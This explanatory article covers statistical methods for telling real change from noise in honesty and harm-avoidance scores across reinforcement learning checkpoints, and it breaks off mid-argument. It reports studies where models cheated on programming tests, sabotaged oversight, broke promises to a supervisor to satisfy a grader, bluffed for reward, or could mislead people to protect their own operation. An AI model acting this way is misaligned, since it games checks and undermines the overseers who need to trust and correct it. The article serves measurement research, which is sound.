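# Seed and run-to-run variance in measurements of honesty and harm-avoidance during reinforcement learning

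## What is measured, and three claims that need different evidence

Reinforcement learning is a stage of language model training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and often supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Developers use reinforcement learning mostly to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check, but the training adjusts the same parameters that control everything else the model does. Researchers therefore save copies of the model during training and test them for traits such as honesty and harm-avoidance, the tendency to refuse or avoid actions that would hurt people.

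The scores on those tests go up and down over a training run. Some of this movement is real change in the model, and some is chance: which questions the test contains, which answers the model happened to give, how a judge scored them, and which random choices were made during training. A single curve is not enough to separate the two, and the additional evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim.

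### How reinforcement learning changes a model

The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem. The answers differ because it picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has learned. A grader gives each answer a reward, for instance 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The updated model then answers the next problems, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

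A popular version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of its group. The algorithm reinforces answers with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. If a model gives eight answers and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

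The original formula also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this division gives extra weight to questions the model solves almost always or almost never, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, which omits it. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers all earned the same reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the three methods amount to different treatments of that standard deviation.

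The advantage calculation does not include honesty. If the grader checks only the final number, an answer that reaches it honestly and one that reaches it by a trick get the same advantage. Training can still make a trait more or less common when answers with it tend to score better or worse than answers without it.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a full-scale GRPO run. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question, for a total of more than five million answers. The reward covered only correctness and format. Each answer depended on random draws. A number called the training seed fixes such draws, and a different seed would have produced a somewhat different model.

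### How a checkpoint gets its score

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved at some step of a run. DeepSeek's engineers tracked their model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, as it rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. Researchers who study dispositions track a *disposition score*, which is the share of test items on which the model behaves honestly or avoids harm or, in some studies, a judge's average rating of such behaviour.

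*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's answers to neutral and pressure prompts about the same fact. One item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Neutral questions, asked several times, establish what figure the model gives when it has no reason to misstate it. A pressure prompt puts the same fact into a situation where telling the truth conflicts with another aim. A second language model, the judge, extracts the figure from each reply, and a program compares them. If they differ, the item counts as a lie, and the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies.

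MASK does not count evasive replies as lies. It also does not count replies from a model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently, because a model with no settled belief about the poverty rate cannot lie about it. So if training makes a model more consistent about facts, more of its replies can count as lies, even if it is no more willing to lie.

The simplest harm-avoidance items are requests that a model should refuse. Kaplan uses 35 of them from HarmBench, a public collection. Such an item might ask for a phishing message aimed at pensioners' bank accounts, and the model is scored on whether it refuses or complies.

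Other tests place the model in a detailed scenario. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in an essay on whether AI systems drift away from good behaviour as developers modify them, give the model a memo about a proposed law on compulsory off-switches for AI. A lobbying team wants arguments against the law, and the model can supply either an accurate technical assessment or misleading exaggerations that would protect its own freedom to operate. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, use a programming task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to touch a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

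These tests are often short. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes models against detectors of harmful and dishonest behaviour, and scores honesty on 100 prompts from MASK and harmfulness on 100 from JailbreakBench.

The automated judge also makes errors. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated verdicts matched theirs in 86.4% of cases. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after a change, as long as the biases stay the same. This is reasonable when the model's answers stay similar in kind, but reinforcement learning can change them. The answers of DeepSeek's model grew steadily longer over its run, and a judge may misread long answers more often than short ones.

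### A fall from 80% to 76%

In a hypothetical run, the first checkpoint scores 80% for honesty on 100 questions and the last scores 76%. On a chart, it would look as if the model were slowly becoming less honest.

The usual first check is the *standard error*, which measures how far a score would typically fall from its true value if someone repeated the test with new questions and new answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for language models. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100). The *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 72% to 88%. If researchers computed many intervals this way, and the assumptions behind them held, 95 in 100 would contain the true value.

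The four-point difference also has a standard error, about 5.9 points, because both scores are uncertain. Its interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 7. The *p-value* is about 0.49, meaning that if the two checkpoints were equally honest, and every other assumption of the calculation held, a gap of four points or more would turn up in about half of such tests. It does not mean there is a 49% chance that they are equally honest, a misreading that Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn against in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Nor does a high p-value show that nothing changed, since the interval includes a fall of 15 points, which would be serious.

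With 1,000 questions, the size of MASK's public set, the same two percentages would give an interval from 0.4 to 7.6 points of decline and a p-value of 0.03. (Both sums treat the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Comparing the checkpoints question by question usually gives a sharper answer.)

For the run with 100 questions, a reader cannot yet exclude any of these explanations:

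- The model did not change, and its sampled answers simply came out differently the second time. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, notes that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two different models.
- The model changed on these questions, but not on the wider range of questions they stand for.
- The answers changed in length or style and the judge reads the new style more harshly, or the model became more consistent about facts and so gave MASK more lies to count.
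- Honesty did fall in this run, but it would have risen in another run of the same procedure.
- The procedure lowers honesty in most runs, because dishonest answers earn more reward.
- The procedure lowers honesty in most runs although the reward has no bearing on it.

A longer test addresses the first two but not the others. The p-value also assumes that the comparison wasn't chosen for its result. If a researcher tested twenty checkpoints and reported the most striking pair, a p-value of 0.03 is very weak evidence of a difference between them.

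### Three claims

Someone who publishes the curve might be making any of three claims.

1. This checkpoint scores differently from that one.
2. This *recipe* tends to change the trait. A recipe is everything about the training that is fixed by choice: the starting model, data, reward, algorithm and settings.
3. The recipe changes the trait by *selection*, because the reward favours answers with or without the trait, or by *decay*, a loss that recurs across runs although the reward does not bear on the trait.

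Each claim has its own *unit of replication*, the thing a researcher must repeat independently before the claim holds beyond the case at hand.

Comparing two checkpoints requires repeated questions and answers. Højmark and colleagues did this with checkpoints from early and late in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. They first trained some copies of each checkpoint on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, and other copies on documents saying that it rewards honesty. In one scenario, the late checkpoint broke its promise to the supervisor in 87% of trials after the first set of documents and 9% after the second, compared with 40% and 24% for the early checkpoint. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance in the sampled answers cannot explain why the gap is 78 points for the late checkpoint and 16 for the early one. A second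 scenario, about falsified reports, showed the same pattern.

All of that concerns a single run. Ten thousand more trials would measure those two checkpoints more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much the results vary between runs. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguished conclusions about one pretrained model from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, Sellam and colleagues trained the language model BERT 25 times, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. A claim about a reinforcement learning recipe likewise needs multiple complete runs, from starting model to final model, with different seeds. Without them, we can't rule out that a four-point fall is *random wandering*, change whose direction differs from run to run and averages out near zero.

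Højmark and colleagues' results provide some evidence against this worry. The late checkpoint became more sensitive to the grader's preferences, while its sensitivity to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed comparatively little. Random drift would be less likely to produce so specific a pattern. Their cautious conclusion that reinforcement learning *can* increase this tendency seems well supported. Their broader claim that more reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to side with the grader would need more runs.

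Repeated runs can show that honesty falls under a training recipe without showing why. To establish the cause, a researcher has to change the reward, hold the rest of the recipe fixed, and repeat the runs under both rewards. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides an example to follow. One of its tasks asks whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" is always rewarded, because no test can confirm it, so a model can earn reward by calling a faulty program correct. The verdict "buggy" has to come with an input that exposes the fault. Under one reward scheme, "buggy" is rewarded only if a checker confirms that the input works. Under the other, it is rewarded at random, at the rate at which the starting model would have succeeded. The two schemes give the same average reward when training begins.

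In a logic task with the same structure, four runs were trained under each reward at a single payoff setting. All four checker runs ended between 68% and 85% honest, and all four lottery runs collapsed into bluffing. All eight runs used the same starting model and algorithm, so the reward is the likely cause of the difference.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a comparison of this kind, but without repeated runs. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tests, and by the end it cheated about 80% of the time. Its rate of sabotaging oversight rose, while the rate fell for a baseline model that almost never cheated. This suggests that the difference came from what the training rewarded. But because there was only one model on each side, the comparison cannot show how much two runs under the same reward would have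 differed.

### Why the distinction matters

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning preserves or erodes the values that a model acquired in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports preservation. After the same later training, a model whose pretraining text contained extra discussion of well-behaved AI showed 9% misalignment, compared with 34% for a model with ordinary pretraining text. However, this compares two kinds of pretraining and does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work suggesting a possible explanation for preservation, which is that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers tends to settle on behaviour close to the starting model's. In *Value Drifts* (2025), supervised fine-tuning set most of a model's values, and preference training on common datasets then changed them little, though stronger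 signals could change them more. The o3 and o3-mini results are evidence for erosion.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that further training on chemistry texts, without reinforcement learning, lowered every model's value scores. Models trained on the desired values from the start of pretraining still scored higher than the others. The success rate of direct jailbreak attempts rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. These results can support or undercut a claim that values "persisted", depending on whether one looks at the models' ranking or their absolute levels.

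Clymer and colleagues doubt that drift without selection is common in current models. They note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training for honesty or harmlessness and still reasons mostly benignly, and that most known misbehaviour resembles either pretraining data or behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded. Their own small fine-tuning test was inconclusive. One model drifted little, and another's misalignment score rose and then fell.

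The three claims also call for different remedies. If the reward selects for dishonesty, developers need to change the reward. If honesty decays, mixing earlier safety examples back into training may be enough, as it was in the chemistry experiment, where jailbreak success returned to about 2%. If the direction of change varies from run to run, there is no consistent cause for either remedy to address, and a developer would do better to train several times and test each result.

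## How much a score moves when the model has not changed

If a researcher tests the same checkpoint twice, the two scores will usually differ. *Evaluation noise* is variation in a disposition score when the model has not changed. It comes from the choice of questions, the sampling of answers, the judge's verdicts, and the hardware and software, which can alter the model's output slightly even with random sampling switched off.

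### Questions and answers

Suppose a test has n questions and the model answers each one K times. Every question has a true honesty rate, the share of honest answers the model would give if someone asked it endlessly. The *between-question variance*, B, measures how much these rates differ from question to question. The *within-question variance*, W, measures how much the answers to a single question differ, averaged over all questions. For a question with honesty rate x it equals x(1 − x), which is largest at 50% and zero if the model always behaves the same way. Miller shows that the variance of the average score is

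B/n + W/(nK)

and the standard error is its square root. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data noise and the second prediction noise.

If a model is 80% honest on 500 questions and each answer is scored as honest or not, B and W add up to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With one answer per question, the standard error is √(0.16/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, however the 0.16 is split between B and W. The split matters only when the model answers each question more than once. If the model is always honest on 300 of the questions and honest half the time on the other 200, B is 0.06 and W is 0.10.

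| Questions | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.79 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.48 |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 1.26 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.18 |
| 500 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.26 |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.80 |

Extra answers stop helping once W/K is small compared with B. Here, five answers to each of 500 questions give no more precision than one answer to each of 1,000 questions, and more answers to those 500 questions cannot bring the error below 1.10 points. In Miller's example, where the rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two answers per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but more answers can remove at most two thirds. Since a realistic scenario takes more work to write than to run again, a handful of answers per question is often a sensible compromise.

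A common shortcut is to run the whole test several times and report the spread. This captures only the second term, because the questions are the same each time. Wang points out that a training curve has the same limitation. Every checkpoint faces the same questions, so the variation along the curve contains no question noise. The second term is enough for someone who cares only about those questions, but a claim about honesty in general needs both terms. In the extreme case, a test runs one scenario 300 times, so n is 1. It can measure behaviour in that scenario very precisely and still be a poor guide to behaviour in any other.

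### Related questions

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but in many tests they aren't. A researcher might write one scenario about a faulty product and turn it into five questions by changing the customer or the size of the bonus. A model that lies in one version will probably lie in the others, so the five versions provide less information than five unrelated questions would.

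Miller's *clustered standard error* corrects for this:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be similar, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

Suppose the 500 questions form 100 groups of five, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The groups contain 2,000 ordered pairs in total, with an average covariance of 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. These pairs add 2,000 × 0.08 / 500² = 0.00064 to the 0.00032 variance for independent questions. The total is 0.00096, which raises the standard error from 1.8 points to 3.1. If the five answers in every group always agreed, the standard error would be 4.0 points, the same as for a test with 100 independent questions.

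The correction can be just as large on real tests. Miller computed it for Anthropic models on three such tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was about three times the simple one. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large.

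Repeated answers to one question also form a group. Treating 2,500 answers to 500 questions as independent would give an error of 0.8 points in the example above, when the correct figure is 1.26. The *evalci* library avoids this by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

### What happens when researchers run a test again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses words. At 0 it always takes the most probable next word, and at 1 it draws words with the probabilities it has learned. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

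Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers. With the temperature fixed at 1, so that only the seed varied, 13% to 24% did. Labels varied most on requests where the right response is debatable. Fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed for 89% of the requests about copyrighted text, and for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Some of the changes were mild, between refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as a refusal lowers the average share of requests with more than one label from 25% to 11%.

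A total score varies less than these figures might suggest, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of refusing each of a quarter of the 876 requests and always behaved the same way on the rest. W would be 0.0625, and random sampling would add a standard error of only 0.8 points to the overall refusal rate. On 35 requests, the number Kaplan takes from HarmBench, the same assumption gives 4.2 points. So one answer per request can be enough to estimate the average over a long test, but it is a poor way to learn how the model treats any particular request.

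The most direct measurement for honesty comes from Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*. They edited the weights of five small open models, without reinforcement learning, to make them resist orders to lie. They then compared the edit with simpler methods, such as telling the model in the system prompt to be honest, on about 260 questions from LIARS' BENCH in which the model is instructed to deceive the user about a fact.

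A supplementary experiment repeated the comparison with two more sampling seeds. Nothing else changed, yet the edited models' honesty rates varied by 0.8 to 4.6 points. The edited Llama model, for example, scored 93.5%, 88.9% and 91.6%. This is about as much variation as the formula predicts. For the least honest of the five models, which scored around 56%, the answers alone could contribute a standard error of up to 3 points, so its range of 4.6 points over three seeds is not surprising.

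The gaps between methods varied even more, because both methods' scores were noisy. On Phi-4-mini, the edit led by 6.9 points with the first seed, 0.8 with the second and 3.4 with the third. Across the three models where the edit had looked clearly better, three of the six new confidence intervals included zero, so a team using only one of those seeds would have reported no clear advantage. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues pooled all three seeds, the edit still led on these models, by 3.7 to 7.8 points. On a fourth model, OLMo-2-1B, the edit trailed the honesty prompt by 3.1 points with the first seed, which was too little to tell from chance. With all three seeds pooled, it trailed by 7 points, a clear difference.

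Scores can vary much more on small tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each. Accuracy varied across seeds by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions worth 3.3 points each, and by up to 13 points on a test with 40 questions.

They also tested several models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model. On AIME 2024, the recent gains they examined were within the range of variation that the starting model showed when only the seed changed. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests, but in the new tests its three models averaged between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. However, another model, DeepScaleR, improved across several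 tests, and reinforcement learning produced clear gains when it began from base models that had not yet learned to reason like the distilled model.

The AIME figures also show that re-running a model with new seeds captures only part of the uncertainty in its score. The starting model's score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten seeds, but the full standard error for a score of 28.7% on 30 questions, counting both terms of the formula, is about 8.3 points. Because variances add, the choice of questions must contribute about 6.7 points, which re-runs on the same questions cannot measure.

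### Why temperature zero is not a cure

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce sampling noise, unless the model will run at that setting in use. Consider a test with one-word answers, where the probability of an honest answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, every probability above 50% becomes 100% and every one below becomes 0%. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the previous sum of B and W. The score is therefore no more precise than with one sampled answer per question, and repeating the questions can no longer improve it.

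The average can shift as well. If the probabilities run from 33% to 100%, the honesty score rises from 67% to 75%, because every question on which the model would lie 40% of the time now counts as fully honest. The score then hides lies that the test is meant to detect.

Wang found the same tradeoff in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer programs. At temperature 0.2, most of the noise in comparisons between pairs of models came from the choice of questions. At 0.8, most of it came from the sampled answers, though the total hardly changed. On most other tests, the sampled answers contributed more noise than the choice of questions at ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1. All of Wang's data comes from tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance may differ for measurements of honesty or refusal.

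Even temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can change with the hardware or with the other requests in the same batch. If two candidate words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In Larsen's experiment at temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer all five times for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Most of these differences did not change the label, but between 5% and 12% of requests still received more than one label.

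Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and average scores on AIME 2024 differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Hardware does not explain all of this difference. The averages were over ten seeds and still had a standard error of nearly 2 points, so five such averages would typically span about 4 points by chance. Even so, testing early checkpoints on one cluster and late ones on another would be careless.

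### What the judge adds

Some judge error is random. Larsen checked requests for which all five answers at temperature zero were identical, so any difference in their labels had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests with Llama's answers and for 9 of 154 with Qwen's. It ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. Averaging over more answers and questions reduces this kind of error.

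They do not correct for how strict a judge is. Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label about 35,000 answers from two of the models. The two judges agreed on 89% of the answers, but Llama labeled 87% as refusals and Claude only 80%, so the choice of judge moved the refusal rate by nearly 7 points. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues replaced a small judge with GPT-5.6, honesty rates changed less, by at most 4 points. In their test, a keyword program could label most answers without any judge.

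*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much each part of a test contributes to the total uncertainty. In one experiment, three judges scored 141 answers from four commercial models to safety prompts, using several wordings of the judging instructions. Differences in overall strictness between judges made up 44% of the variance of the average score. Another 17% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12% from judges reacting differently to the wording. Differences between the test items contributed about 21%.

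The usual standard error leaves out most of this variation. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected figure, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as it indicated. The problem gets worse as tests grow, because adding items shrinks the error bar without reducing the error that comes from relying on one judge. In a simulation based on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons. Using three judges and three wordings on the safety test would have cut the standard error roughly in half, at nine times the cost.

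It is debatable how much of this matters for a training run. Messing's correction is for claims that should hold whichever judge a researcher picks. When the same judge scores both checkpoints, its constant strictness should cancel out, as Kaplan argues, unless it treats the two checkpoints' answers differently. Messing's calculation leaves out that possibility, and Larsen's results give some reason to worry about it. Across all temperatures, Claude gave conflicting judgments on 0.4% of pairs of identical Llama answers and 3.6% of pairs of identical Qwen answers. If a judge's reliability depends that much on which model wrote the text, it may also change as training alters a model's style.

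### When the bad behaviour is rare

The usual standard error formula fails for rare behaviour. If a model commits no harmful act in 100 transcripts, its estimated rate is 0% and the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/100) = 0, which would mean we are certain the model is safe.

A better approach is to find the highest true rate at which a clean result would not be surprising. If the model acts harmfully in a share p of transcripts, the chance that 100 transcripts are all clean is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. Zero harmful acts in 100 transcripts are therefore still compatible with a true rate of 3%, or 30,000 harmful acts in a million conversations. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of transcripts, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean ones. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, both available in *evalci*, also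 work for zero counts. Their upper limits here are 3.7% and 3.6%, slightly higher because the intervals are two-sided.

This arithmetic assumes independent transcripts. We learn much less about situations the test didn't include from a hundred transcripts of ten scenarios than from a hundred independent ones. Small increases are also easy to over-read. If an early checkpoint has no bad acts in 100 transcripts and a later one has three, all three bad acts would land in the later batch about one time in eight even if the two checkpoints were equally safe.

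Rare failures also matter more when users can try again. Larsen found that in 454 combinations of request and model, about 13% of the total, the model complied at least once in 20 answers. For half of these, a user who kept repeating the request could expect to succeed within about two attempts.

### Inconsistency as a trait of the model

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure variation between answers for its own sake, rather than treating it only as an obstacle to measuring the average. They want to know whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically, since the two kinds of failure carry different risks.

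To find out, they put the same question to a fixed model many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right behaviour. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance. The paper's main results use a version of this split for probabilities, but the version for squared errors is easier to follow and gave similar results.

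If an honest answer scores 1 and a lie scores 0, a question with honesty rate x has a bias² of (1 − x)² and a variance of x(1 − x). Two hypothetical checkpoints both score 80% on 500 questions. The earlier one lies 20% of the time on every question. Its error of 0.20 consists of 0.04 bias² and 0.16 variance, so its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 80%. The later one is always honest on 400 questions and always lies on the other 100. Its error is also 0.20, but all of it is bias².

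Training could turn the first model into the second without moving the honesty score. The change would matter because the second model lies predictably, so developers could find the topics it lies about and work on them. The first might lie about anything, but asking it several times and taking the majority answer would usually give the truth. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on a science test, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias did not change.

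Larsen's data suggests that two models can have similar average refusal rates but differ in consistency. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.3% of the time, but 18% of requests produced mixed labels with Gemma and 27% with Llama.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning changes consistency in this way. Hägele and colleagues studied finished models rather than following a model through training. They found that errors became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer, across science questions, programming tasks and a set of safety questions. This suggests that the errors of DeepSeek's model may have become more incoherent during training, since its answers grew longer. But Hägele and colleagues also found that allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, which suggests the opposite.

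A researcher can easily check for such a change by collecting two answers to each question at every checkpoint. In the example above, both checkpoints would score 80%, but the two answers would disagree on about 32% of questions at the earlier checkpoint and on none at the later one.

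## Whether two checkpoints of one run really differ

Any two checkpoints have different parameters, so we compare their behavior. A checkpoint's *expected score* is the average it would get over unlimited questions of the kind in the test, with unlimited answers to each, while the judge, temperature, system prompt and all other settings stay fixed. A *real change* between two checkpoints is a difference in their expected scores. The definition fixes the settings because two checkpoints can differ under some settings but not others.

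### Comparing answers question by question

Both checkpoints usually answer the same questions. If the test happens to contain many questions that tempt a model to lie, both scores will be low. A *paired comparison* removes this shared luck by looking at the difference on each question. If the early checkpoint scores aᵢ on question i and the late one scores bᵢ, the difference is dᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ. Miller gives the standard error of the average difference over n questions as

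SE(paired) = √(Var(d)/n), where Var(d) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

The unpaired formula leaves out the covariance between the two checkpoints' scores. Two checkpoints from one run nearly always tend to be honest on the same questions, which makes the covariance positive and the standard error of the difference smaller than the unpaired formula gives.

When each answer is either honest or a lie, we need only count the answers that changed in each direction. In the hypothetical fall from 80% to 76% on 100 questions, four more answers must have changed from honest to a lie than from a lie to honest. The total number of changes can vary, and it determines the standard error.

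| Honest to lie | Lie to honest | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 15 | 5.8 | −15.4 to +7.4 |
| 12 | 8 | 4.5 | −12.7 to +4.7 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.1 | −10.1 to +2.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | −7.8 to −0.2 |

The top row is roughly what we would see if the two sets of answers were unrelated, and it matches the unpaired result. The interval in the bottom row excludes zero, but the formula is unreliable with only four changes. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

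Some verdicts will differ even if the model has not changed. The model from the earlier example is always honest on 60% of questions and honest half the time on the rest. If it answers 100 questions twice, about 20 verdicts will differ. They will split 12 to 8, or more unevenly, in about half of such cases, so an unchanged model could easily produce the second row.

Pairing also makes it more useful to sample several answers per question, because it cancels most of the noise from the choice of questions, and much of the remaining noise comes from sampling the answers. If the model above answered each of the 100 questions ten times at each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference would fall from 4.5 points to 1.4.

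Wang found gains of this kind on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

### Kaplan's procedure

Kaplan made the most complete comparison of this type for dispositions. The comparison used supervised fine-tunes rather than checkpoints from reinforcement learning, but the same procedure can be used for both.

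Kaplan fine-tuned the open models Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Each fine-tune used the same 6,000 medical questions, but the share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. Kaplan compared each harmful fine-tune with the one trained only on correct advice. This baseline matters because even training on correct advice weakened refusals. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 with reasoning switched off.

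The test questions covered three traits. Thirty question stems tested whether the model would pass up chances to gain resources or influence beyond what its task needed, and another 30 tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these stems came in six wordings, making 180 questions for each of the two traits. The harmful-request test had 35 questions, each with one wording. Another language model classified the replies.

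Paraphrases of the same stem are related questions, so Kaplan computed intervals by resampling whole stems. A program draws 30 stems at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference between the two models on those stems. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

Every model configuration answered every question twice. Comparing the two sets of answers is a *null test*, because they are independent measurements of the same model and their true difference is zero. Across 40 configurations, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged 0.6 points. Two of the 40 intervals for the difference excluded zero, as expected with a 5% error rate. One of 40 excluded zero for accepting oversight, and none did for harmful requests.

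This is good evidence that the intervals aren't badly wrong, but 40 comparisons are too few to reliably detect a mild fault. If the true error rate were 10%, there would still be two or fewer false alarms about one time in five. The null test also reuses the same questions, so it doesn't measure the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

The judge contributed little of the noise. When it scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5%. In six self-interest comparisons, judge inconsistency made up 2% to 16% of the variance for single replies, and the tested models' randomness made up 73% to 96%. The rest came from real differences in how much the fine-tuning affected each question.

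Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision far more than a better judge would. Those percentages understate the case for more questions, because random variation between replies averages out over hundreds of replies, while differences between stems average out over only 30. Where the fine-tuning had its largest effect, the similarity of paraphrases tripled the variance of the result, so the choice of stems was probably the main source of uncertainty there.

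### What a finding of "no change" rules out

A test that finds no significant change may be too small to detect one. The *minimum detectable change* is the smallest true change that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. At the 5% level, a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of the results would fall short of that threshold. A true change 0.84 standard errors larger would be found 80% of the time, so the minimum detectable change is 2.8 standard errors.

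In Kaplan's study, the smallest detectable change ranged from 2.5 to 23 points. It was lowest for self-interest in Qwen with reasoning on, which gave the good answer about 95% of the time and so varied little. For the same trait, it was 6.5 to 11 points in Qwen without reasoning and in Llama. For the 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many stems.

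The formula also works in reverse. To detect a change of size δ, a test needs about

n = 2.8² × Var(d)/δ²

questions. For the model that gives different verdicts on 20% of questions when tested twice, Var(d) is about 0.2, and detecting a four-point change takes about 980 questions. If each checkpoint answers every question five times, about 200 questions are enough, provided the change is similar on all of them. Rare behaviour needs far more data. Kaplan calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

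Once the results are in, an *equivalence bound* states the largest change that could still be present when none was detected. Kaplan defines it as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. (The interval is 90% because the claim involves two tests, one for a rise and one for a fall, each at the 5% level.) Three self-interest comparisons found no significant change, but they support very different conclusions:

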